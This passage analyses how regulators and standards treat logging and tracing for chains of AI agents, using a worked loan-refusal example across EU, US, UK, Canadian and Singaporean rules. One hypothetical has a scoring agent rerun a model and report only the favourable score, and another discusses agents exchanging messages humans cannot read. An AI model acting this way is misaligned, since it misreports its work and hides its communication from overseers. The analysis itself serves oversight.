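The applicant's agent is clearly one of the "other AI systems" that a provider's monitoring must take into account under Article 72(2). It is less clear whether four agents that the Commission counts as one system are "other AI systems" in relation to each other, although paragraph 75 describes the parts of a combination as "several AI systems". The answer makes little difference, because the provider must monitor the performance of the whole system anyway.

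A provider can meet the duty to analyse without storing every exchange, but it needs suitable data. To find out whether applicants with a certain brand of assistant were getting better rates than people who negotiate for themselves, a lender would have to record which assistant it had dealt with. Article 72 gives the lender no right to that information. According to Nugteren, the Commission's separate draft guidelines on transparency require an agent to disclose that it is artificial where it is likely to interact with a person, but they do not address several agents that jointly shape one output.

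Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, so a pattern of refusing women after parental leave could qualify. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. It may start with an incomplete report.

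If the lender buys income verification from a supplier, it might have to work out in those 15 days whether its own scoring agent or the supplier's marks caused the pattern, while the supplier holds some of the evidence. If the supplier's product is not itself high-risk, the supplier has no duty to report under Article 73. The article also bars a provider that is investigating an incident from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities. An automatic update to the supplier's model could destroy the same evidence without either firm intending it. The lender can guard against this by requiring the supplier, in their Article 25(4) agreement, to preserve the old version after an incident.

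### Each provider sees only its own part

Nugteren argues that these difficulties all stem from the Act's assumption that each provider can assess the risks within its own control. She thinks this assumption fails once agents from different companies interact. Each provider analyses its own system's interactions, and there is no mechanism for combining the findings. After an incident, each provider reports from its own logs. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, so no authority receives the whole account.

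Her evidence that combinations can be dangerous is mixed. She cites an experiment in which the models Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, against less than 3% when used separately. But the paper behind it, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, concerns people who deliberately combine models to do harm, not two firms' agents interacting in ordinary business. The Flash Crash of 2010 is a closer parallel. A single sell order set off reactions among trading algorithms that briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual system had malfunctioned.

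Nugteren's main technical proposal is that agents carry verifiable identifiers. She wants the European standards bodies to develop communication standards that cover identifiers, authentication and logging across providers. In the loan negotiation, the lender's log would then record the identity of the applicant's agent and its maker. If both sides also logged the same number for the conversation, an investigator could match the two logs without either company holding the other's data.

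She also proposes that providers document how their agents behave under competitive and cooperative pressure, and disclose where they have not tested them with other agents. She wants guidance on when companies must investigate incidents together and the minimum they should share. Under her proposals, users and researchers could notify the AI Office of suspected failures that no single company's log reveals.

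Her most far-reaching suggestion is that the Commission consider adding agents to Annex III once they pass a threshold of autonomy or capability that takes into account how far they act on their own initiative and how sensitive their tools are. The applicant's agent, which can read her bank statements and commit her to a loan, might well pass it. Article 12 would then apply to the agent's maker.

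### The case against wider duties

Adding an agent to Annex III is a blunt way to obtain a log, because its maker would also take on risk management, conformity assessment and all the other duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission defends a short, exhaustive list as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on most systems. An agent that compares loans for its user is plausibly one that the list should leave out.

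Shared logs also carry risks. The log of the applicant's agent could contain her bank statements and the highest rate she would accept. If the lender could obtain it, she would lose her bargaining position in the next negotiation. Even if only investigators could obtain it, each extra copy of her data would increase the risk of theft. Suppliers similarly worry about exposing methods they regard as trade secrets.

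Other laws already cover part of the problem. A lender that discriminates can be liable whether its own agent or a supplier's agent made the decisive assessment, so it has a reason to require good records by contract. Nugteren accepts that the Act should not cover every risk from interacting agents, and that competition law may be the better tool against collusion. She also acknowledges that providers cannot test their agents with every possible partner, that there may be more exchanges than people can review, and that identifiers are at an early stage and need pilots before they become compulsory. Investigators often struggle to find the agent at fault even with complete logs.

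These objections apply more to shared logs and a longer Annex III than to identifiers, which reveal little about the applicant or the supplier's methods. New duties would also add least where a lender buys from a supplier, because they can already settle who logs what in their contract. The lender and the maker of the applicant's agent have no such contract. With an identifier, an investigator would at least know which company to ask, though the answer would still depend on whether that company had chosen to keep a log.

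## What a record of an exchange contains

Once an investigator knows which company to ask, the answer they get depends on what that company's log contains. Article 12 states the purposes of a high-risk system's log but lets the provider decide most of its contents. Two draft standards and several voluntary formats are more detailed, and some directly address hand-offs between agents.

### From a legal purpose to a specification

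An engineer cannot test a system against a phrase such as "events relevant for" monitoring. Harmonised standards translate legal requirements of this kind into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards in ten areas, including record-keeping.

The lender's risk assessment might list possible discrimination against women after parental leave. The lender would then classify each "irregular" mark as an event to log and specify that the entry include the time, the application number, the mark and the agent's version. A tester could submit a made-up application with two low months and check that the entry appears.

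A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority has to prove that the system does not comply. The presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. It applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, which an annex matches to individual clauses.

Following a standard is voluntary because the legal duty comes from Article 12, and a provider can meet it in another way. The lender could design its own log, but it would then have to show for itself that the log serves the three purposes, probably to a supervisor who uses the standard for comparison.

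### What the international draft requires

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, usually called 24970, is a planned international standard for AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* contains the draft that national standards bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, so the drafters' choice of verb determines what systems of several agents must do to comply.

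Under the draft, logging functions must make it possible to trace connections between events and log entries, but only if tracing is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's intended purpose and technically feasible. The provider must also consider risk when it decides which events to detect and log. Where applicable, its technical documentation must justify those choices, specify the structure of the log data and cover interfaces with other systems.

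Entries should have timestamps, remain interpretable over time and, where feasible, appear in the order the events happened. The draft mentions only as a possibility that logs be "human-interpretable", meaning that a developer or auditor can understand them without complex tools.

The draft is more explicit than the AI Act about exchanges between systems. Its list of sources for a log includes "interacting AI systems (such as decision handoffs, multi-model coordination)", and another list includes communication between a system and its components. One of these would cover the income agent's message to the scoring agent, wherever the lender draws its system's boundary. But both lists set out what sources *can* include, so neither obliges the lender to record the message. That obligation would have to come from the lender's own risk assessment.

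A log entry can have five parts: a timestamp, an identifier for its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself (the "payload") and a severity level. The lender could record "10:00:04, income agent, income check, irregular, medium". The payload could also be a full sentence or a block of numbers, since the draft does not require a particular format.

The draft also lists triggers for writing a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests, signs of unwanted bias, model drift and human intervention. None is specific to messages between agents. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) gives most space in its summary of the required information to errors, including error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. It lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers as other context. This emphasis is more useful for a system that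 crashes than for one that works as designed but treats people unfairly. When the income agent marks two low months as irregular, nothing has failed, so a log built mainly around errors would miss that decision.

According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and the relevance of an event can shift as the system interacts with other AI systems. A lender that set its list of events to log at launch would therefore need to revisit it, for example after connecting a new supplier's agent.

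### What the European draft adds

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* connects logging to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard, 24970, as supplying the technical foundation and the European one as placing it within the regulation. The European draft lists 24970 among its normative references, so anyone who follows the draft must also meet the parts of 24970 it relies on.

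The draft defines an event, which the Act does not, as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If the income agent should have sent the scoring agent a result and did not, the missing hand-off is an event. This is useful because a log of sent messages would not show the omission. The draft's examples are mostly about equipment and data, such as sensor readings, inputs from connected systems, accuracy and security status, and do not mention messages between agents.

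Its definition of traceability for Article 12 could matter more. The logs must allow "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender might be able to show both with version numbers, inputs and outputs, but not explain why it refused a particular applicant. The definition also leaves out the applicant and the deployer as readers of that account.

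On this point the draft seems to require less than Article 12, whose purposes include identifying risks to fundamental rights. Other clauses partly compensate. The provider must set a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and the hazards it has identified. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A version number would rarely be enough to attribute unfair refusals to the income agent.

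The table of contents of the German standards body DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists separate clauses for the Act's logging purposes and another on continually reassessing which events to log.

### Where the two drafts stand

According to Smith, 24970 had just become a final draft in June 2026, and the European standard had reached public enquiry, when national bodies and others comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development. The catalogue entries for the two European drafts give planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of 24970. The second entry predates the final draft, so its publication date may have changed.

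If the dates hold, lenders will have about six months between publication and 2 December 2027, when Article 12 starts to apply to them. The Commission must also review a standard and cite it before the presumption takes effect. It has done both for EN 18286, which covers quality management, and announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

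CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to save time. AI standards can skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If this applies to the logging standard, its first version could keep the May 2026 definition of traceability even if commenters object to it.

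Few people outside the committees see how drafters settle such wording. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How a trace works

Neither draft is needed to build a working trace, because engineers have long used traces to find faults in software that runs on many machines. Each entry for an agent's step needs five pieces of information:

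- a trace identifier, the same for every step of one application
- a step identifier, unique to that step
- the parent step, meaning the step that triggered this one
- a timestamp
- the version of the agent and of the model behind it

When the income agent sends its finding to the scoring agent, the software that carries the message attaches the trace identifier and the income agent's step identifier. The scoring agent's software copies the trace identifier, creates a new step identifier and records the income agent's step as the parent. An investigator can then start with the refusal and follow the parent steps back to the application form.

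Without these identifiers, separate logs cannot reliably link one agent's output to another's. Suppose the lender processes two applications at once. The income agent's log shows "irregular" at 10:00:04.2 and "regular" at 10:00:04.3. The scoring agent's log, on another machine, shows a score of 581 at 10:00:04.1 and one of 702 at 10:00:04.5. The first score appears to come before either finding, which is impossible if each score depends on a finding. The scoring agent's clock may be running slow.

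Better clocks would help, but even perfect timestamps would not show which finding went into which score. Matching "irregular" with 581 assumes the effect the investigator is trying to establish. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport set out the underlying logic in 1978. The order of events on one machine is known, and a message must be sent before it is received. Without a record that connects a particular sending with a particular receipt, an investigator has no basis for saying that an event on one machine influenced an event on another.

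Parent steps can also leave out where an agent's information came from. In a supervisor layout, a manager agent calls the income agent and then the scoring agent, so both have the manager's step as their parent. The trace shows who delegated the work, but not that the scoring agent used the income agent's finding. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates information about who passed authority to whom from information about where content came from and where it can flow. To record where content came from, the lender would add a field to the scoring step that lists its inputs and the steps that produced them. The same field would help when agents communicate through a shared folder, if it identifies the version of the file the agent opened.

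### OpenTelemetry and the default setting

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and tools for traces, and many firms already use it for ordinary software. It calls each step a "span". Every span has a trace identifier, its own identifier and, unless it is the first, a parent. A span can also link to others that influenced it but are not its parent, which would cover the manager agent's case.

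The project's conventions for generative AI add standard names for operations such as invoking an agent or running a tool. They also define fields for the agent's name and identifier, the model the software requested and the model that produced the response. The conventions were still under development in 2025.

The conventions make the fields for message content optional. These fields hold the instructions to the model, its input messages and its output messages, and the conventions advise developers of logging tools not to record them by default. A firm can switch recording on, or store the messages elsewhere and put a reference to them in the trace. The default is sensible because messages can be very long and often contain personal data. But a lender that installs a tool with this default and never changes it will have a record that the income agent ran, but not of what it reported. Some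 products set their own defaults, so the lender has to check.

### One application, logged twice

The first version of the log contains only metadata, which is information about each step but not the content of the messages. All five lines have the trace identifier LN-2041, which the lender has linked to the refused applicant's file.

| Step | Parent | Time | Agent or tool, with version | Model | Event |
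|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10:00:01.2 | Intake agent 3.1 | M7 | Hand-off to income agent |
| 2 | 1 | 10:00:04.8 | Income agent 2.4 | M7 | Hand-off to scoring agent |
| 3 | 2 | 10:00:05.9 | Scoring agent 5.0 | S3 | Hand-off to decision agent |
| 4 | 3 | 10:00:07.3 | Decision agent 1.8 | M7 | Call to letter tool |
| 5 | 4 | 10:00:07.9 | Letter tool 1.2 | None | Success |

The second version keeps all those fields and adds the content.

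| Step | From and to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake agent to income agent | Stated salary 3,000 a month. Twelve bank statements and three payslips attached. |
| 2 | Income agent to scoring agent | Average salary 2,817. Ten months at 3,000, two at 1,900. Treat income as irregular. |
| 3 | Scoring agent to decision agent | Score 581, after deducting 40 points for irregular income. |
| 4 | Decision agent to letter tool | Refuse, because the score is below 600. Give irregular income as the reason. |
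| 5 | Letter tool to decision agent | Letter 7715 sent. |

With metadata alone, the lender can establish that all four agents ran, in what order and in which versions. It can see that the income check took the longest and that no human reviewer appears between the application and the letter. Across thousands of applications, it could also check whether refusals increased after version 2.4 of the income agent replaced version 2.3. These facts are useful for monitoring and may largely meet the European draft's definition of traceability. The lender still cannot tell from them why the application was refused, because any of the four agents could have caused the refusal.

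The second version does explain it. Without the deduction the score would have been 621, which is above the minimum of 600, so the "irregular" mark determined the outcome. An analyst could also collect these marks to check for discrimination.

Even the full messages leave some questions open. The log does not show why the applicant earned less in two months, because no agent requested an explanation. The lender needs the bank statements to check whether the income agent read the figure of 1,900 correctly. The log of a single application also cannot settle whether irregular income deserves a deduction of 40 points, because that is a question about the design of the score.

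As a middle option, the lender could add two coded fields to the metadata, "income: irregular" and "deduction: 40". These would explain this refusal with much less personal data than the full text. However, coded fields capture only the factors their designer expected. If the income agent had added "applicant seems unreliable" to its message and the scoring agent had acted on it, only the full text would show this.

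### Two proposed formats

*Agentic process evidence*, from the software company JFrog, proposes a record format with two layers. Its main example is code written by agents, but its definition of a process also includes business tasks such as resolving a support case, so the format could be adapted to lending. Each run of an agent produces a session log. When the task is finished, a signed statement lists the outcome, the person accountable for it and the session logs that contributed. The statement comes last because the outcome often has no identifier when the first agent starts. For the lender, the statement would connect the refusal letter to the four agents' logs, a link that separate transcripts lack.

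The session log should be as complete as possible, including prompts, the model's written reasoning, replies and the results of tool calls. The only mandatory fields are the session identifier, the name and version of the software that runs the agent, and an ordered list of events with identifiers and times. The parent session, the agent's identity and the model are optional. A log could therefore follow the format and still not show that the income agent's session led to the scoring agent's, so a lender with several agents should require all three. *Agentic process evidence* describes a design but reports no results from using it.

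*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* starts from the decision instead of the agent's session. Its record has six parts:

- the context, including the data available at the time
- the logic that produced the result
- the boundary with other systems
- indicators of the decision's quality
- any human override
- the timing, with protection against later changes

The aim is to let a reviewer judge a decision as well as repeat it. Rerunning the model on the same inputs would give the lender another score of 581, but would not show whether the model was fit for purpose or the right data was available.

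The paper uses a fraud check to show where evidence gets lost. A transaction scores 0.72 and passes because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the transaction turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs the score, the threshold and the rule that compared them. Different subsystems may log these in different formats and keep them for different periods. The lender would have the same problem if it deleted its scoring log after six months but kept its decision log for five years. In the seventh month it could still show that it requires a score of 600, but not how it calculated the applicant's score.

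The paper rates how well four kinds of system can fill in the six parts. Systems that follow fixed rules can fill in five by design, while systems of agents cannot fully fill in any because their evidence is scattered. These ratings come from the paper's own analysis, not from tests on working systems. The rating for systems of agents seems too pessimistic for a lender that runs all four agents itself and gives them a common trace identifier, since it can record the inputs, scores and thresholds at each step. The rating is more realistic when an outside supplier runs one of the agents and doesn't share the details.

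### Singapore's voluntary framework

IMDA's voluntary framework for agentic AI gives firms less detail about fields and more about priorities. Under it, firms should monitor their agents after deployment and choose what to log based on the purpose of the monitoring, such as intervening while an agent is working or finding faults later. They should prioritise high-risk actions, such as changing database records or making payments. The framework also favours giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that someone is answerable for what it does.

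This advice suits agents that act on the outside world. A lender following it would start with the refusal and the letter. The income agent's mark decided the case, but a firm that followed the priorities mechanically could overlook it because it changes no record and moves no money.

### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable but does not prevent them. One common method is a hash chain, in which software calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, from each entry combined with the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes "irregular" to "regular", that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither do the ones after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the firm should also have the latest hash signed with a key that person cannot use, or give a copy of it to an outsider. *Agentic process evidence* points out that a valid signature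 does not show that a record is complete or true, and that the paper's own signed format does not prevent deletion. If the income agent misread a payslip and logged the wrong figure, the chain would protect that figure from undetected changes but would not reveal the mistake.

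## What bank guidance on model risk asks of interacting models

Bank supervisors have separate guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused quantitative model. This guidance is for finding mistakes that a log alone would not reveal.

A bank that follows this guidance keeps an inventory of its models. Independent reviewers normally validate each model before the bank starts using it, by examining its design and testing how well it predicts. The bank then monitors the model in use and documents its design and limits. For the lender's credit score, a validator could check whether borrowers with irregular incomes default more often, and whether the difference justifies deducting 40 points.

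Little of this work depends on a record of each run. Validators can work largely from data on past loans, and the inventory has one entry for the scoring model however many applicants it scores. A bank could therefore have an excellent validation file and still be unable to trace an individual application through its agents.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the main American guidance on model risk for fifteen years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 11-7 called for documentation detailed enough that people unfamiliar with a model could understand its operation, limitations and key assumptions. This was close to a readability standard, but it covered only the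 description of a model and not the data that one model passed to another.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller ones with many complex models.

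*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, describes the new approach as based on materiality, which depends on a model's purpose and on how much business relies on it. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The lender's score determines who gets a loan, so it would need much closer scrutiny.

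SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. An examiner therefore couldn't fault the lender merely for skipping a step in the guidance, but could if the omission led to unsafe lending.

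### What footnote 3 leaves out

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Footnote 3 also puts generative and agentic AI outside the guidance's scope, on the ground that they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

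The same footnote leaves each bank to govern excluded tools through its own risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are not exempt, because general risk-management expectations still apply to them. Other laws, such as the record rules for broker-dealers, apply regardless of SR 26-2. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) is more critical, arguing that bankers must now work out many of the answers on agentic AI for themselves. Both points are fair, because the lender still has to control its agents, but the federal guidance that its model-risk staff know best no longer covers how to do so.

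### A scoring model behind an agent

Suppose the lender is a bank with $50 billion in assets, and its score comes from a conventional statistical model fitted to past loans. A language-model agent prepares the inputs, calls the scoring model as a tool and passes on the result. SR 26-2 would divide the system roughly as follows.

| Part of the system | Position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| Income agent, which marks the income as irregular | Outside, as agentic AI |
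| Averaging twelve salaries to get 2,817 | Outside, as simple arithmetic |
| Scoring agent, which calls the scoring model | Outside, as agentic AI |
| Statistical model that produces the score of 581 | Covered |
| Rule that refuses scores below 600 | Not itself a model, but part of how the bank uses one |

The guidance still covers the scoring model when an agent calls it, since the principles apply to traditional statistical models under footnote 3. The model's validators also have a reason to check the income agent, because input quality is one factor in a model's risk and the agent's "irregular" mark is an input. They could compare the agent's marks with the bank statements for 200 applications. That would show how often the agent is wrong, but not what it passed on in the other cases.

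The larger gap is that SR 26-2 does not ask for a record of an agent's calls to a model, or of its choice between the results. For example, the scoring agent could call the model with the "irregular" mark and get 581, call it again without the mark and get 621, and report only the second score, so that the applicant gets the loan. The statistical model would have worked correctly both times, so its validation file would show nothing wrong. For a bank in the EU, Article 12 would fill much of this gap once it applies.

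### Risk from models in combination

Under SR 26-2, sound practice includes assessing model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. Aggregate risk depends on "interactions and dependencies among models", on shared assumptions, data or methods, and on anything else that could harm several models' outputs at once. This is the closest the guidance comes to addressing agents that exchange information.

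Suppose the income agent feeds three scoring models, for mortgages, credit cards and personal loans, and each deducts 40 points for irregular income. A new version of the agent marks 20% of applicants' incomes as irregular, up from 8%. In each portfolio, 12 more applicants in every 100 lose 40 points, so the average score falls by 4.8. Each scoring model still calculates as designed. Three separate monitoring teams might each dismiss a drop of that size, but someone who looked at all three portfolios together would see a common cause.

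The guidance probably covers this case, though that is not obvious, because the component that changed is an agent and agents are out of scope. The three scoring models are in scope, and a shared source of faulty data could affect them all. This reasoning does not extend to the hand-off between the intake agent and the income agent, since both are agents, except where an error there reaches a score.

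Even where the passage applies, a bank can act on it without storing messages. It could record in its inventory that the income agent feeds three models, and test all three before installing a new version of the agent. Under the guidance, the inventory should contain enough information to understand risks individually and in aggregate, but the guidance does not list any fields.

### Two sentences on documentation

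The passage on documentation is two sentences long. The first states that adequate documentation supports effective model risk management. The second mentions uses such as keeping operations going, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and helping to fix faulty models. The passage no longer includes SR 11-7's test of whether an outsider could understand the model.

Under SR 26-2, validators also assess and document a model's design, including its main assumptions and the choice of data, and a bank that customises a vendor's model should document and justify the adjustments. This documentation describes the model or changes to it, not a particular run.

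The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology. The bank should still understand the product's design and performance, and compare its results with actual outcomes. A bank can therefore rely on a model without seeing all of its workings, provided it has other evidence that the model works.

### The promised request for information, and what examiners do meanwhile

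When the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) said in its news release that they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it as of early December 2026. Troutman Pepper's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier request, from March 2021, in which five federal agencies asked about risk management and obstacles to using AI.

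Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in routine examinations, especially higher-risk uses such as lending and customer verification. The agencies were mainly gathering facts and had not required specific practices. State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, have gone further in one respect. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

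In late September, Pape (2026) accurately wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The OCC partly changed that on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework concerns the AI that banks use now. The title uses the term that a recent executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence".

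The OCC (2026) framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems and leaves other models to SR 26-2. Its sixteen components include model risk, performance monitoring, and documentation and auditability. It suggests that banks classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency they have given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. This approach suits the income agent, because its mistakes can determine loan decisions.

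Under the OCC framework summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider interdependencies when it classifies a use, and may monitor systems in real time. Its resilience arrangements may cover outside agents that reach it through its own channels, such as an applicant's assistant. Its data governance may extend to data the system creates, including prompts, outputs, logs and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text or other content. The OCC therefore expects some of this data to be numerical, and treats it as something to govern rather than avoid.

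All these points use the word "may", and Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or requirements for banks. It does indicate what an examiner might ask, and a lender that could not explain how its agents depend on one another would have difficulty answering.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

The British guidance is firmer. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, set out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) explains that they apply only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital, so a small consumer lender would normally fall outside them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite", and notes that the PRA has added no rules specific to AI.

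SS1/23 also defines a model more broadly, allowing qualitative outputs. The income agent's "irregular" mark could therefore be a model output in London, though it is out of scope in New York. Under the principles, firms should use their inventories to identify interdependencies between models. They should also have documentation from which an independent expert could understand how a model operates and reproduce its results. A chain of agents would be hard to document to that standard without describing what each agent passes to the next.

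The PRA has kept SS1/23 current but has not rewritten it for agents. In October 2025, it discussed AI under the statement with 21 firms (PRA, 2025). Since 16 April 2026, under the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), firms with approved internal models have also had to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23. The statement's expectations are not conditions for approval of an internal model, according to the PRA's marked-up text (2026).

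Canada's federal supervisor, OSFI, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers federally regulated banks and insurers of every size. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods, so the lender could not leave its agents out of the inventory on the ground that they are new. When institutions rate a model's risk, they can consider its degree of autonomy, among other factors.

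MAS, Singapore's financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The guidelines are separate from IMDA's voluntary framework. Under the proposal, which covers generative AI and AI agents, firms should keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess each by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Reliance is a useful test for a chain of agents because the scoring agent relies completely on the income agent.

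### Whether validation needs readable messages

There is a serious argument that model-risk guidance requires banks to keep the messages between their agents readable by people. SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. If the income agent sent the scoring agent a block of numbers, those experts could not tell whether it encoded only irregular pay or also something about the applicant's sex, which would make the assessment hard to challenge.

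The argument fails in the United States because the agents are outside the guidance and the guidance is not enforceable. The argument would be doubtful even without footnote 3. SR 26-2 says that examining a model's theory may be impractical, and lists interpretability measures and comparison with other models as alternatives. The experts could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. This test can reveal unequal treatment without anyone reading the message that caused it, but it finds only the differences that someone thought to test.

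The argument is strongest for a large British bank, which has to document its models well enough for an outside expert to understand them. But this requirement applies to the model, so the bank could have its agents write out their findings in plain language for a few hundred test applications and give those to the validator. It could then run the system with a channel nobody can read, as long as it could show that the two versions behave alike.

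## When a message between agents is a record under sector rules

Guidance on model risk, such as SR 26-2 in the United States, lets a bank discard most of what its agents send each other. Securities firms, hospitals and drug makers are also subject to binding record rules, which regulators mostly wrote before AI agents existed. Some of these rules require a firm to keep the communications it sends or receives. Others require a record of actions, such as placing an order or changing a file, and cover a message only if it is part of the action.

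Suppose a broker runs three agents. The client agent chats with customers, the portfolio agent decides what to buy or sell, and the order agent places the orders. A customer writes that she might need some of her savings within two years. The client agent tells the portfolio agent "short horizon, low risk", and the portfolio agent tells the order agent to sell 500 shares, which it does at a loss. When the customer complains, the broker has the chat and the order, but the message that explains the sale went from one program to another. A rule about actions covers the sale, but a rule about communications covers that message only if two programs can communicate in the legal sense.

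### Rule 17a-4 and "business as such"

The main American rule on brokers' communications is Rule 17a-4(b)(4) under the Securities Exchange Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 17a-4 in 1935 along with Rule 17a-3, which lists the records a broker must create. The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a broker to keep the originals of all communications it receives and copies of all it sends, "including inter-office memoranda and communications", if they relate to its "business as such". The broker must keep them for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

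Paragraph (b)(4) of SEA Rule 17a-4 does not define "business as such", and its only guidance on "communications" is that the term includes certain sales scripts and telephone recordings. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, publishes the rule with official interpretations beneath the relevant paragraphs, but its *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025) has none under (b)(4).

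Firms nevertheless take the paragraph seriously because the SEC has enforced it with large fines. Between December 2021 and early 2025, the SEC brought about 100 actions against brokers, investment advisers and others over "off-channel" messages, such as texts on personal phones that the firm had not archived. The fines totaled more than $2 billion, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

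Most firms settled, but Arete Wealth Management fought the charge in court. It argued that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague, and that some staff texts, about compliance and outside sales, were unrelated to its securities business. In February 2026 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the charge, observing that "as of now, the rules say what they say". The decision came early in the case and concerned texts between people. Even so, a broker would now find it harder to defend a narrow reading of "business as such".

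### Whether a prompt is a communication

Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* (2026) sets out the arguments about employees who use AI. In its example, a compliance officer uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a procedure for reviewing employees' securities trades. The firm adopts the draft, which turns out to lack key elements. FINRA asks who wrote it, and the officer has kept neither the prompts nor the answers.

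The officer could argue that communication happens between people, and that a prompt is more like a search query or an instruction to a spreadsheet. The officer could also say that a question about compliance is not about the business of trading securities. Diamond and Sheridan acknowledge in a note that Arete made a similar argument and lost.

A further argument is that, because the rule mentions inter-office memoranda and communications, the SEC may have meant to include no other one-sided communications. This is the least convincing of the three arguments, because "including" normally introduces examples, not a complete list.

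But a prompt goes to a company whose staff may review it, so the officer is arguably communicating with them indirectly. Diamond and Sheridan support this with *United States v. Heppner*, in which a court held in February 2026 that documents obtained from a generative AI system were not privileged. They infer that the ruling makes sense only if people could see the exchange. That inference goes too far, because a person can lose confidentiality by giving a document to an outside company even if nobody there reads it.

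Their other arguments for retention are better. FINRA already treats what a chatbot tells customers as the firm's own communication. An exchange with an AI system also looks like a conversation, and the SEC has long applied the rule to messages regardless of technology. Above all, the prompts would show how much care the officer took, which an examiner would want to know. If the officer had emailed a colleague instead, the firm would probably have had to keep the email.

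Neither regulator has settled the question. Diamond and Sheridan think the current SEC is unlikely to seek large fines over missing prompts, but they warn that a later administration might. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, also calls the question undecided but reports that firms are moving towards keeping such exchanges.

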